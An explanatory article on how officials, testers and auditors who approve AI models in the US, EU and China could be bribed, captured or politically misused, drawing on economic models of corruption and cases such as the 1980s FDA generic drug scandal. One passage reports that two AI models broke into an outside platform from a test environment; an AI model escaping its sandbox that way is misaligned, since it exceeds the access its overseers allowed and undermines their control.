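# Capture and corruption of the officials and auditors who approve AI models

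## Who can approve or block an AI model, and what capture means

Approval authority over AI is the power to allow, delay, restrict or forbid the release of an AI model. It can rest on a statute, or merely on a company's reluctance to defy officials who ask it to wait. Until 2023 hardly anyone held this power, and developers tested their own models and released them when they chose. By the end of 2026, officials in Washington, Brussels and Beijing each held some version of it over frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day. Six American companies had also promised to hire outside auditors to monitor the safety of their models.

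Anyone who can approve or block an AI model can misuse that power. An official can sell a decision or use it against an opponent. A regulator can also come, over years, to see every question as the regulated firms do, which political scientists call regulatory capture. How likely these are depends on who decides what and how much discretion the rules give them.

AI approval is usually compared with the approval of medicines. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) examine whether the methods of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) would suit frontier models. They define approval regulation as a regime in which the regulator requires a firm to test its product first, then uses the results to decide whether the firm may go ahead. This definition excludes the many rules that require tests but give the regulator no veto, and the many licensing schemes that restrict market entry without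 requiring experiments.

### The United States: a voluntary review with a secret threshold

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June 2026. Section 3 gave a group of agencies 60 days to complete two tasks. The lead agencies were the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA, which handles signals intelligence) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, which helps defend civilian networks).

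The first job was a classified benchmarking process to test how good a model is at advanced cyber operations, with a threshold above which the model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA determines whether a model is covered, and must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA.

The second was a voluntary framework. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model in development counts as covered, and can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model early to "trusted partners". The developer and the government can choose those partners together.

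Section 3 also includes a disclaimer that nothing in it authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". On paper, then, a developer can decline the review and publish. Section 5 adds the clause, standard in executive orders, that the order creates no right anyone can enforce in court, so a company that thinks the NSA has misclassified its model cannot sue under the order.

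This may be less voluntary in practice than it is on paper. *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*, a legal analysis on Mondaq, concludes that the administration wanted participation to produce something close to the result of mandatory approval. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) mentions that the administration separately required the developer Anthropic to suspend access to one model with advanced cyber capabilities. A company that has seen this happen to a competitor, or that sells to federal agencies, has good reasons to agree to a request.

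The agencies finished the framework on time, but the White House kept it private. An official told Axios for *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) that the administration did not have to broadcast the framework just because it was unclassified. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Outsiders still had no text when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) on 10 September, and they have only second-hand accounts of the contents. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) cites unnamed people briefed on the White House meetings, who said that the framework covers only closed models (whose developers keep the weights to themselves) and that various officials share the review, with no single office in charge.

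There is also a civilian testing body in the Commerce Department, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in 2024 to let it test their models, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI later did the same, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reports that CAISSI has no permanent leader and is allocated $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

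### The European Union: powers that mostly bite after release

The European Commission's powers are firmer in law. Its AI Office has enforced the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. The office can demand technical documentation, run its own evaluations, require corrective steps and issue fines (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). The maximum fine is 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026).

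*Article 93*, as worded in April 2026, gives the European Commission the strongest power. The Commission may "request" that a provider comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Although the text says "request", a provider that ignores one can be fined. The Commission may request risk reduction only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk at Union level. Providers keep procedural rights throughout.

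A provider can launch a model without the Commission's approval, so the European veto works mainly by withdrawing models already on sale. The Commission has begun gently, with the AI Office sending its first formal requests for information on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some went to developers and covered safety, security and independent external evaluation; others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. If the answers fall short, the office can carry out its own evaluation.

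### China: filing that works as a permit

China comes closest to Carpenter and Ezell's definition. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect on 15 August 2023. Article 17 applies to any public service with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity", which is broad enough to cover almost any general chatbot. The provider must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. In practice, the provider of a large model also submits the service itself to the regulator's provincial office, which reviews the documents and can test the product before the central office decides. The Measures do not cover research or internal use that never reaches the public.

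"Filing" sounds like notification. But a public service that launches without it risks suspension, and so the filing does the work of a permit.

China's cybersecurity standards committee set numerical pass marks for the assessment in technical requirements issued in February 2024, which a national standard replaced in November 2025. Under the 2024 requirements, the assessor samples at least 1,000 test questions and must find at least 90% of the answers acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a set it should answer. Much of the test material concerns political and social content, so a pass is little indication of the cyber capabilities that worry the NSA. Although the pass marks are published, someone still has to judge which answers are acceptable.

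### How an auditor can hold a veto that no law gives

An auditor here means an outside body that gives a formal opinion on whether a developer meets a standard. An evaluator tests models or safeguards and reports the findings, without necessarily certifying anything. Neither can forbid a release, but an auditor's opinion can come to serve as an approval.

Under an accord with the Trump administration, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to aim for a first meeting of an independent board committee on compliance by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. If an auditor declined to give a clean opinion on a model due for release the following week, the company could still release it. But its directors would then have a written warning on file, which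 a plaintiff's lawyer could use if something went wrong. Insurers and large customers might also ask for the opinion before signing a contract. Once releasing the model would cost more than waiting, the auditor would in effect have blocked it.

Medicines offer a precedent, since insurers don't license anything but people still adapt to their lists. Carpenter and Ezell describe the American insurance market as a "de facto regulator" because a patient who wants the insurer to pay needs a recognised provider and a listed product.

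Governments can also have outsiders evaluate models for them. A recital of the AI Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, provides for independent experts to carry out evaluations on the AI Office's behalf. A report by an expert who holds no public office could then be the basis for a recall. Some American state laws and bills go further and give audits legal weight of their own.

### Where discretion enters

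Discretion is an approver's freedom to decide either way without breaking a stated rule. Every regulator needs some. The American scheme gives approvers a great deal of discretion, and outsiders cannot see most of it being used.

The threshold for which models are covered is secret, and according to Axios' sources the framework does not clearly define "state of the art" or "national security risk", the two ideas on which coverage depends. An official who wanted to spare one company a review, or impose one on its competitor, would face few written rules against it. The Federation of American Scientists, in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside check. The order's wording is a bit less clear than that, because several agencies develop the benchmarks and "such a determination"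 could refer to the threshold alone. But the order names nobody else to decide which models meet the threshold.

There is a legitimate reason to keep test questions secret. Once a test circulates widely, models can learn it, and their scores become much less informative. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes how the company Scale AI withheld the data for DualChem for this reason. DualChem is a set of 600 chemistry questions that Scale AI built with CAISSI and ran on roughly 30 frontier models. It also illustrates why it matters who writes a test. Government evaluators often need private expertise, and the people who have it tend to work in or near the industry. This isn't improper in itself, but the selection of questions can tilt a result before any official sees it.

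Executive Order 14409 sets a threshold for entering the review but no standard for passing it, so outsiders cannot tell what finding would lead officials to ask a developer to hold back.

Reviewers also have discretion over timing. The order allows "up to" 30 days, so they could spend five days on one company's model and thirty on another's. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. A bill that Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November 2026 would make NSA review compulsory, with a 30-day deadline that could be extended by another 30 days. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the bill would let the developer deploy if the government misses its deadline. This prevents officials from blocking a model by delaying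 its review, but it also lets an official help a developer by missing the deadline.

Finally, the order contains no criteria for choosing the trusted partners who get early access, and Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) found it unclear whether any foreign government would qualify. Early access is valuable because partners can find and fix holes in their systems with a tool that others lack. Juan Londoño, a policy analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, warned that government involvement could "open the door to potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration, according to Tom's Hardware. His warning is not evidence that this has happened.

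### Corruption, capture, political misuse and honest mistakes

An approver can err through wrongful approval, which clears a model that should have been stopped, or wrongful refusal, which stops or delays a model that should have been cleared. These errors harm different people, and the harms differ in how visible they are. A wrongly approved model may cause a widely reported incident, while the users who would have gained from a wrongly delayed one may never learn what they missed.

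A little algebra helps to sort out the causes. Let *p* be the probability that a model would do serious harm if released, *H* the size of that harm, and *B* the benefit the public loses if officials hold back a harmless model. An approver who cares only about the public should clear the model when the expected harm is smaller than the expected loss from refusal:

*pH* < (1 − *p*)*B*, or equivalently *p* < *B* / (*B* + *H*).

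If the harm would be 99 times as large as the benefit, the approver should clear the model only when *p* is below 1%.

An honest error is a wrong estimate of one of these quantities, made in good faith. Carpenter and Ezell give the example of stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis, none of which included a severe enough fall in house prices.

Corruption is the use of entrusted power for private gain, whether or not money changes hands. A corrupt official weighs a personal benefit along with *B* and *H*. A government tester who reports a low cyber score because the developer has hinted at a well-paid job is corrupt, even if the job never comes. Corruption can also produce wrongful refusals, as when a competitor pays for a delay or an official threatens a delay to make the applicant pay.

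Regulatory capture is a steady shift in a regulator's decisions towards the interests of the firms it regulates and away from the public's. For example, the staff of a testing office might learn most of what they know from the three largest laboratories. After some years, they might regard any test the laboratories find burdensome as unscientific, and their estimates of *p* and *H* might gradually fall. Each decision would look like a fair technical judgement on its own, and everyone involved might be honest. Capture can also produce strict rules that mainly keep out newcomers. The Decoder suggested that OpenAI's call for mandatory pre-release testing reflected business interests as well as real safety concerns, since large, well-funded companies can bear such reviews more easily than small ones.

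Political misuse means using approval authority to reward allies, punish opponents or extract concessions unrelated to the purpose of the approval. The decision then depends on who is applying. If two models had the same test results, and officials held one for the full 30 days because its maker's chief executive had criticised the president, that would be political misuse even if no official gained financially.

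These can overlap, and a single institutional change can raise more than one worry. Two former officials told AP that CAISSI staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics feared that decisions would be politicised and that the government might mute findings in deference to the technology industry. Others thought that closeness to the president could bring the centre prominence and money. The facts AP reported show a change in who can pressure the testers, but do not establish that anyone has done so.

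The four causes can lead to the same decision, so they are hard to tell apart from outside. Corruption investigators look for a benefit and its link to a decision. Capture appears, if at all, as a pattern over many decisions, and political misuse appears as unequal treatment of similar cases. When the threshold and tests are secret and no outcomes are published, an outsider cannot make any of these comparisons.

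### What an approval regime needs in order to work

The inequality above assumes that somebody can estimate *p*. For frontier models, that is the weakest assumption, and Carpenter and Ezell's analysis bears most directly on capture here. They list the conditions that let approval regulation work for medicines and compare frontier AI with those conditions.

| Condition | Medicines | Frontier AI, as Carpenter and Ezell saw it in 2024 |
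|---|---|---|
| A definable thing to regulate | A molecule, registered before human trials | Further training or added software can change a model's risk after review |
| Identifiable firms | Costly research and patents make sponsors visible | A few well-known developers, but cheaper training could multiply them |
| Tests that measure the risk | Known harms, such as liver damage, and large samples | No well-established indicators of catastrophic risk |
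| Visible testing | The regulator follows the trials on roughly the firm's schedule | Developers hold the records and have reasons to share little |
| Visible development | Insurers and prescribers make secret sales difficult | Laboratories could work unannounced, though large training runs leave traces at data centres |

They added that none of this shows that approval is impossible. Drug regulation took most of a century to develop. The American law of 1906 allowed federal officials to remove bad medicines from sale, and pre-market review followed only in the 1930s. The FDA also falls short of its own ideal. Companies promised 85 follow-up studies for drugs it approved in 2008, and five years later they had completed 26.

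Since 2024, regulators have still had trouble seeing what happens inside AI companies. In July 2026 two OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face from a test environment. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post. The Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff when its powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Carpenter and Ezell count more than 60,000 bank examiners in American government agencies in 2022. There are far more banks than frontier developers, so the ratio proves little by itself, but a team of 36 will have to rely on the companies for much of its information.

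Two of the conditions that help approval regulation work also raise the risk of capture and corruption. Carpenter and Ezell think approval may be more feasible in an industry with few firms, because the regulator can monitor them all. But a small number of firms can also organise a lobby more easily, and they employ most of the people a regulator might want to hire. Carpenter and Ezell also say that drug companies behave well in front of the FDA because their profits depend on a stream of future approvals. An AI developer that releases a new model every few months would depend on its approver even more, and an official could use that dependence to seek favours.

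## Officials who sell approvals

Whether an official sells an approval depends partly on character, but economists have made much progress by treating the decision as a weighing of gains against risks. Robert Klitgaard, an economist who advised governments on corruption, calls it "a crime of calculation, not passion". In *International Cooperation Against Corruption* (1998), he expects many officials to give in when bribes are large, detection is unlikely and penalties are small.

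### The lowest bribe worth taking

The standard model comes from *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers* (1974), in which Becker and Stigler asked how a government should pay the people who enforce its rules so that they do not sell their decisions. The economist Benjamin Olken presents a short version in his MIT lecture *Corruption Lecture 2*.

An official earns a wage *w* and could earn *v* in another job. Someone offers a bribe *b*. With probability *q* the bribe comes to light, and the official loses both the bribe and the job and has to live on *v*. Otherwise the official keeps the wage and the bribe. On average, then, taking the bribe is worth *qv* + (1 − *q*)(*w* + *b*), and refusing it is worth *w*. The official is indifferent when the two are equal, which simplifies to:

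*w* − *v* = *b*(1 − *q*) / *q*.

The left side is what the official stands to lose. Rearranging gives the lowest bribe worth taking:

*b* = *q*(*w* − *v*) / (1 − *q*).

A government can raise this figure by paying officials more than they could earn elsewhere, or by catching more of those who sell approvals. Becker and Stigler suggested that the state charge officials a fee for the job equal to the value of the extra pay. The official would then earn only the market wage overall, but would still have a lot to lose by being dishonest. In theory, the government could save money by auditing very rarely and raising pay to compensate, since the fee would cover the higher pay. Olken points out that once a government has collected a large fee, it is tempted to dismiss the official on a pretext and sell the job again.

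*Corruption in Developing Countries* (Olken and Pande, 2012) adds a personal cost of dishonesty, *d*, which varies from person to person and raises the lowest bribe an official will accept by that amount. People with a low *d* have the most to gain from working in a corrupt office, so they may gradually fill it.

### An invented example

All the numbers in this example are invented. An official can hold back a frontier model for 30 days, and the delay would cost its developer $600m in lost sales and lost ground to competitors. If caught taking a bribe, the official would lose $7m, counting future salary, pension and the value of staying out of prison. The chance of detection is 10%, and the authorities confiscate any bribe they discover. The lowest bribe the official would accept is therefore:

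0.1 × $7m / 0.9 ≈ $0.8m.

The developer would come out ahead by paying anything below $600m. That leaves about $599m of room for a deal.

A higher salary barely changes this. If the official had twice as much to lose, the lowest bribe would rise to about $1.6m. It would reach $600m only if the official had $5.4bn to lose, which is more than any civil service pays. If the government relied on detection alone to reach $600m, it would have to catch nearly 99% of bribes.

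Now suppose that exposure would also cost the developer $10bn in prosecutions, cancelled contracts and lost customers. The expected loss from paying exceeds the $600m gain once the chance of detection passes 6%. At 10%, the expected loss is $1bn, and a developer that did the sum would refuse to pay.

| Invented case | Official's lowest bribe | Developer's expected result from paying it |
|---|---|---|
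| Starting case: 10% detection, no loss to the developer on exposure | $0.8m | Gains about $599m |
| Official has $14m to lose | $1.6m | Gains about $598m |
| Detection rises to 50% | $7m | Gains about $593m |
| Developer loses $10bn on exposure, 5% detection | $0.4m | Gains about $100m |
| Developer loses $10bn on exposure, 10% detection | $0.8m | Loses about $401m |

The example optimistically treats the developer as a single person who bears the whole loss. An executive whose bonus depends on this quarter's launch may be willing to risk $10bn of the shareholders' money. The threat also has to be believable, and a government might hesitate to inflict a $10bn loss on a company it regards as a national asset.

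### Pay and detection in practice

The evidence that higher pay reduces corruption is thin. Olken and Pande cite a comparison of 31 low-income countries in which doubling government pay relative to manufacturing pay was associated with a fall of only half a point on a six-point corruption index. Even that correlation may not reflect cause and effect, because countries that pay their officials well differ from the others in many ways.

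A study of hospitals in Buenos Aires comes closer to testing Becker and Stigler's model. The city began a crackdown on corrupt purchasing in 1996, and the economists Rafael Di Tella and Ernesto Schargrodsky tracked what hospitals paid for identical basic supplies. Prices fell by about 15% in the first nine months, then rose again to about 10% below their old level. In the first phase, when auditing was probably at its most intense, hospitals with better-paid purchasing officers paid no less than the others, but they did pay less once auditing had slackened. This is roughly what the model implies, because an official who expects to be caught has no reason to take a bribe, whatever the salary.

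Evidence on detection is better. In Indonesia, Olken randomly chose some villages that were building roads and told them that government auditors would certainly visit, when the usual chance was 4%. He then had engineers dig core samples from the finished roads to estimate their true cost. The audits cut missing spending by 8 percentage points, or about 30%, but roughly 19% of the money still went missing in the audited villages. The auditors found fault in 90% of villages, mostly with paperwork such as missing receipts, which would not support a prosecution. Project leaders and village officials also gave more jobs to their relatives, which the auditors did not check.

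So *q* has to be the chance of punishment, which can be far lower than the chance of an inspection. An inspector checking an AI review might find that testers skipped half the planned tests but be unable to prove that anyone paid them to.

Punishment also depends on the people who are supposed to impose it. Olken's lecture describes an Indian scheme that used time clocks to monitor nurses and fined them for absence. Attendance rose by as much as 24 percentage points in the first six months. Local health administrators then began to accept more and more excuses, and after 16 months the monitored nurses turned up no more often than unmonitored ones. Village roads and rural clinics are very different from a classified review of an AI model, so these results can help identify mechanisms but are little help in estimating the size of their effects.

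### Paying for an undeserved approval and paying for a deserved one

If a developer bribes an official to clear a dangerous model, both gain and neither has a reason to report it, while the public bears the risk without knowing. If an official extorts money from a developer to clear a safe model, the developer is a victim and may go to the police, provided it trusts them and doesn't expect the official's colleagues to retaliate when it next applies. Extortion is therefore easier to detect, although a company with $600m at stake may find it cheaper to pay $1m and say nothing.

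Bribery and extortion call for different remedies. Polinsky and Shavell (2001) study both among law enforcers, along with framing, in which an enforcer accuses an innocent person. They warn that measures against extortion can lead enforcers to frame people, which they consider worse. They also discuss paying enforcers a reward for each violation they report, so that anyone who takes a bribe gives up the reward. A similar bonus for AI testers, paid for every dangerous capability they find, would make them less willing to sell a clean result, but it would also tempt them to exaggerate, which would delay safe models.

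Shleifer and Vishny (1993), in *Corruption*, make a different distinction, between corruption with and without theft. In corruption without theft, an official selling a licence passes the official fee on to the government and demands a bribe on top. In corruption with theft, the official keeps the whole payment and can therefore charge the applicant less than the official fee. Corruption with theft is harder to stop because the applicant saves money, and competitors who pay the full fee are at a disadvantage until they start bribing too.

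An AI review has no large fee, but the law requires time and testing. An official who waives the tests for money is giving away something that belongs to the public, much like the clerk who pockets the licence fee. If the official runs every test and then asks for money, the bribe is an addition to what the law requires.

Corrupt officials can demand bribes from everyone, including people who follow the rules. Olken and Pande describe a study in the Indonesian province of Aceh, where researchers rode with truck drivers on more than 300 trips and saw over 6,000 illegal payments to police and weigh-station staff. Drivers of heavily overloaded trucks paid only slightly more than others, and drivers within the weight limit also had to pay, so obeying the law saved them very little.

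The sale of driving licences in India followed a similar pattern. Economists offered some applicants a bonus for getting a licence quickly and gave others free driving lessons. Many people who could not drive got a licence through a paid agent, whose fee did not depend on how well they drove. Applicants who had taken lessons paid less on average, mainly because more of them applied without an agent. If officials charged careful and careless AI developers about the same, a developer would have little to gain from making its model safer before review.

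Klitgaard considers "speed money", a payment for faster service, one of the milder kinds of corruption. That seems right for a passport but less convincing for a 30-day safety review, because testers need the time to find problems. If a developer pays to finish in five days, the model gets less testing.

### Several officials, each with a veto

Shleifer and Vishny's best-known result concerns an applicant who needs permission from more than one official. In a simple version, every applicant goes ahead if the total bribe is 0, nobody does if it is 1, and the number who go ahead falls in a straight line in between.

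One official who controls everything earns most by charging 1/2. Half the applicants go ahead, and the official collects 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4.

If two officials share the power and both must agree, each chooses a bribe while taking the other's as given. The best choice for each is half of what remains after subtracting the other's bribe from 1. Both settle on 1/3, so the total bribe rises to 2/3 and only a third of applicants go ahead. Together the officials collect 2/9, which is less than the single official earned, because each ignores the bribes the other loses when a high demand deters applicants. The problem gets worse with more officials. Five would together charge 5/6, and only one applicant in six would go ahead.

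The result reverses if any one of the officials can grant the permission alone. The officials then undercut each other, and without theft the bribe falls towards zero. With theft, low bribes are harmful because applicants can shop around for the official who will waive the rules at the lowest price.

Under the American framework, various officials reportedly share the review. If each of them can hold up a release, a developer could face several separate demands for payment. If any one of them can approve a model alone, extortion is less of a risk, but a developer needs only one friendly official to get an undeserved approval. The framework is secret, so outsiders don't know which of these is closer to the truth.

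Klitgaard's well-known formula is a rougher guide to the same territory:

*C* = *M* + *D* − *A*, or corruption equals monopoly plus discretion minus accountability.

Klitgaard uses the formula to look for weak points in an institution before anyone has done anything wrong. Global Anticorruption Blog's *Klitgaard's Misleading "Corruption Formula"* criticizes the formula but praises the rest of his work. The letters have no units, so nobody can really add them up. Shleifer and Vishny's result is also a problem for *M*, the monopoly term, because splitting a monopoly among officials who can each refuse approval increases the total bribe.

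It still works reasonably well as a checklist. The American review scores high on discretion because its threshold is secret, and low on accountability because developers have no way to go to court. Monopoly is harder to judge because a developer can in principle decline the American review, whereas China's filing is mandatory.

### A supervisor who hides a finding

Becker and Stigler's official makes the decision, but decision-makers often rely on someone else to find the facts. In *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, Tirole (1985) models this with three parties: a principal who sets the terms, an agent who does the work, and a supervisor who watches the agent and reports to the principal.

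In Tirole's model, the supervisor sometimes obtains proof of how productive the agent is and sometimes learns nothing. The supervisor can hide proof but cannot forge it. If the agent is highly productive and the principal doesn't know it, the agent can collect the same pay for less effort, and will share some of that gain with a supervisor who stays silent. The principal can respond by paying the supervisor at least as much for producing proof as the agent would pay to hide it, or by changing the agent's contract so that less depends on the report. Both remedies have drawbacks for the principal, and Tirole concludes that coalitions of this kind can considerably reduce supervisory effort and communication within an organisation.

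For AI, the government would be the principal, the developer the agent and a testing team the supervisor. A tester who found a way around a model's safeguards could report that a week of attempts turned up nothing serious. The report would look normal, because honest testers also fail to find things. Inventing a dangerous result would be harder, since the developer would ask to see it reproduced. A bribe for a wrongful approval should therefore be less risky than one for a wrongful refusal, at least when officials insist on evidence.

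Under Tirole's model, if burying a finding saved the developer $600m, the government would have to offer the tester a reward on that scale for disclosing it. That is impractically large. A better option is to reduce how much the developer gains by hiding a finding. It would gain much less by hiding one that would require a two-day fix than one that would delay a launch by a month.

### The generic drug scandal

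Events at the FDA in the 1980s tested these ideas. In 1984 Congress made it easier to market generic drugs, which are copies of medicines whose patents have expired. A manufacturer could file an abbreviated application showing that its copy matched the original, without repeating the full clinical trials. The first generic on the market could win customers before its competitors arrived, so a few months mattered a great deal. The Christian Science Monitor's *Drug Bureau Chief Defends FDA on Payoffs* reports that the agency's commissioner, Frank Young, later told Congress that many companies had put "tremendous pressure" on his reviewers.

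Charles Chang, a supervisory chemist in the generic drugs division, assigned applications to reviewers, some of whom worked faster than others. Citeline's *Mylan Diazepam Approval Was Delayed by FDA* recounts his May 1989 testimony that he had "sometimes tried to help some of the smaller companies" by sending their files to the faster reviewers. Pink Sheet, a drug industry trade newsletter, reports that he also described applications going missing for a while and a division director who had little supervision. An official from the health department's inspector general told the same hearing that the division had no internal procedures for reviewing applications. A favoured company could gain months even if no one approved a drug that deserved rejection.

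Mylan Laboratories, a generic manufacturer from Pittsburgh, could not understand why its applications had stalled. In 1987 it hired a private investigator, who went through Chang's household rubbish and found signs that a competitor, American Therapeutics, had given him furniture and a free trip. The evidence reached a House of Representatives subcommittee chaired by John Dingell, which subpoenaed American Therapeutics' records in July 1988.

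Federal prosecutors brought the first charges in April 1989. American Therapeutics pleaded guilty to giving Chang more than $20,000 in furniture, computers and holidays, Pink Sheet reports. Chang admitted taking more than $78,000 from industry representatives. A judge sentenced him to a year of work release, three years of probation, 1,000 hours of community service and a $10,000 fine, according to Pink Sheet's *Former FDA Chemist Chang Gets One-Year Work Release*. Two other chemists, Walter Kletch and David Brancato, each got 30 days of work release. Four FDA employees pleaded guilty to taking illegal gratuities, and none went to jail. The division's director, Marvin Seife, faced a harsher sentence of at least 12 months for perjury, Pink Sheet reports.

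By July 1989, investigators had implicated seven of the office's 30 chemists and consumer information officers, Dingell said in Pink Sheet's *Generic Drug Probe Includes Two More FDAers Being Investigated by US Attorney*. A version of the bribery model in Olken's lecture may help explain why corruption spread so widely there. If colleagues who take bribes don't report each other, the chance of detection falls as more of them join in. Two offices with the same rules and pay can then end up with very different levels of corruption. Olken adds that nobody had yet shown this empirically.

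Not all of Mylan's allegations involved bribes. Its representatives testified that the FDA had delayed approving Mylan's version of the sedative clorazepate to give a new company, Able Labs, a head start. Mylan said it had heard this from an FDA employee, and it attributed the decision to Seife's wish to help a very small firm get established. If true, this was favouritism, possibly well meant. Mylan also sued two former FDA chemists and several competitors in June 1989 over what it called discriminatory treatment of 23 drugs, according to Pink Sheet's *Former Generic Industry Exec Who Went Undercover For DOJ No Longer Debarred*. Mylan stood to gain from these claims, although the guilty pleas bore out its central suspicion.

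Buyers paid for information as well as speed. In a related case, a defendant named Sturm agreed to show a buyer files on the formulations and analytical methods of 25 brand-name drugs that were coming off patent. The buyer was to pay $10,000 in advance and another $30,000 to $40,000 if the information proved useful. The buyer paid the advance, then said the information hadn't been useful. Reviewers of AI models also hold secrets that companies would pay for, including test questions and details of unreleased models.

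These sums are tiny next to the value of reaching the market early. The bribery model gives a range of prices that both sides would accept, and in this case the price was close to the lowest the official would take. Olken and Pande describe a similar case in Peru, where the secret-police chief, Vladimiro Montesinos, kept signed contracts and videotapes of the people he bribed in the 1990s. He typically paid politicians between $3,000 and $50,000 a month, but he paid as much as $1.5m a month to a television station, which had a business to lose. So anyone looking for corruption in a $600m decision might be looking for a bribe as small as a sofa.

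Officials said in August 1989 that they had no evidence of harm to the safety or effectiveness of generic drugs, but they were still widening their inspections, the Los Angeles Times' *FDA to Seek More Power to Punish Drug Companies for Bribery, Fraud* (1989) reported. The investigation had also begun to find fraud by manufacturers. Prosecutors accused a manager at Bolar, another generic company, of rewriting a research notebook before giving it to FDA investigators. A later account, Lachman Consultants' *With John Dingell's Departure from Congress, Maybe It Is Time to Reflect* (2014), mentions secret manufacturing rooms hidden behind false walls.

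Congress responded with the Generic Drug Enforcement Act of 1992. Its main penalty is debarment, a ban on taking part in the drug approval process. Debarment is mandatory for some convictions and optional for others, depending on whether the misconduct concerned a generic application, according to a later review by the minority staff of the House Subcommittee on Oversight and Investigations. A company convicted of a felony over a generic application cannot file another for one to ten years. An individual convicted of a similar felony can no longer work for any company that has a drug application pending or approved. The Act also lets the government end a debarment early for people who help investigators, which gives anyone in a corrupt deal a reason to confess before the others do.

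In terms of the worked example, the Act left the official's salary alone and raised what the payer would lose if caught. A $10,000 fine means little to a drug company, but several years without new products could destroy it. A similar ban would hurt an AI developer badly because its models go out of date quickly. However, the FDA could debar one generic manufacturer and rely on dozens of others, whereas a government that debarred a frontier developer might lose one of its own main suppliers.

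### Two convictions in China

Zheng Xiaoyu ran China's drug regulator from its creation in 1998 until 2005. In May 2007 a Beijing court convicted him of taking cash and gifts worth about 6.5 million yuan, then roughly $850,000, from eight pharmaceutical companies. His wife and son received part of it. The court also convicted him of dereliction of duty for running a programme to reissue drug approvals under national standards with lax checks. According to the Chinese authorities, the regulator approved six fake medicines during that period. China executed him on 10 July 2007.

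The bribes and the fake medicines both support the case against Zheng, but the bribes may not explain all of the fake medicines, because lax checks would also have let through false paperwork from companies that had paid him nothing. The damage spread well beyond the eight companies. Nobody could be sure any longer which of the regulator's approvals were sound, so the government had to start re-examining a huge number of them.

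His case also shows the limits of severe penalties. Even the possibility of execution did not deter Zheng. He may have thought detection very unlikely, or he may not have imagined that a court would impose death for the amounts involved. In Becker and Stigler's model, deterrence depends on the penalty the official expects.

Lu Wei headed the Cyberspace Administration of China, the regulator that now handles the filing of AI services, until 2016. In March 2019 a court in Ningbo sentenced him to 14 years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan for taking bribes of about 32 million yuan (nearly $5m) between 2002 and 2017. Lu pleaded guilty. The court found that he had used several posts, including the one at the internet regulator, to help people with matters such as internet regulation, business operations and promotions.

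Lu's case is proven corruption at the top of the agency, but it is not evidence of corruption in AI approvals, because he left seven years before China's rules on generative AI took effect. The case also has a political side, since the Communist Party's disciplinary body accused him of disloyalty to the leadership as well as of taking bribes. Authorities can have political reasons for pursuing an official even when the evidence against him is good. Klitgaard warns that anti-corruption campaigns can easily turn into campaigns against the opposition, and advises governments to start with offenders from their own side.

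### The allegations against George Tidmarsh

George Tidmarsh became head of the FDA's drug centre in July 2025. That September he wrote on LinkedIn that voclosporin, a drug for kidney disease in people with lupus, was significantly toxic and had no proven direct clinical benefit. The FDA had approved it in 2021. Shares in its manufacturer, Aurinia Pharmaceuticals, fell by about a fifth, and Tidmarsh later removed the post.

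Aurinia sued Tidmarsh on 2 November, alleging that he had used his office to pursue a personal vendetta against the company's chairman, the investor Kevin Tang. Tang had served on the boards of companies where Tidmarsh was an executive and, according to the complaint, had helped to force him out. Aurinia also accused Tidmarsh of trying to extract payments from another business linked to Tang.

Tidmarsh denied wrongdoing and said he had become a target after questioning the legality of a new programme for very fast drug reviews. The health department, citing concerns about his personal conduct, had put him on leave two days before Aurinia filed the lawsuit, and he resigned the day it was filed. His resignation was not an admission, and the complaint gives only Aurinia's account.

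If Aurinia's account is right, this was corruption, with revenge as the private gain. That would be very hard to prove from the post alone, because drug regulators do argue about whether laboratory measures, such as the amount of protein in a patient's urine, are good enough evidence that a kidney drug works. An official could hold a defensible scientific view about a drug and also enjoy hurting an enemy by stating it. The affair also shows that an official can harm a company without using formal powers, since Aurinia's shares fell even though Tidmarsh had not withdrawn the approval or issued any order. A government tester could do similar damage to an AI developer by remarking that its new model looked dangerous.

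### Bribery over AI models

No one has publicly documented a bribe, paid or demanded, over the approval of an AI model, and there is no known criminal case about one. But the opportunity exists, because large sums depend on short delays, and the officials have wide discretion and earn ordinary salaries.

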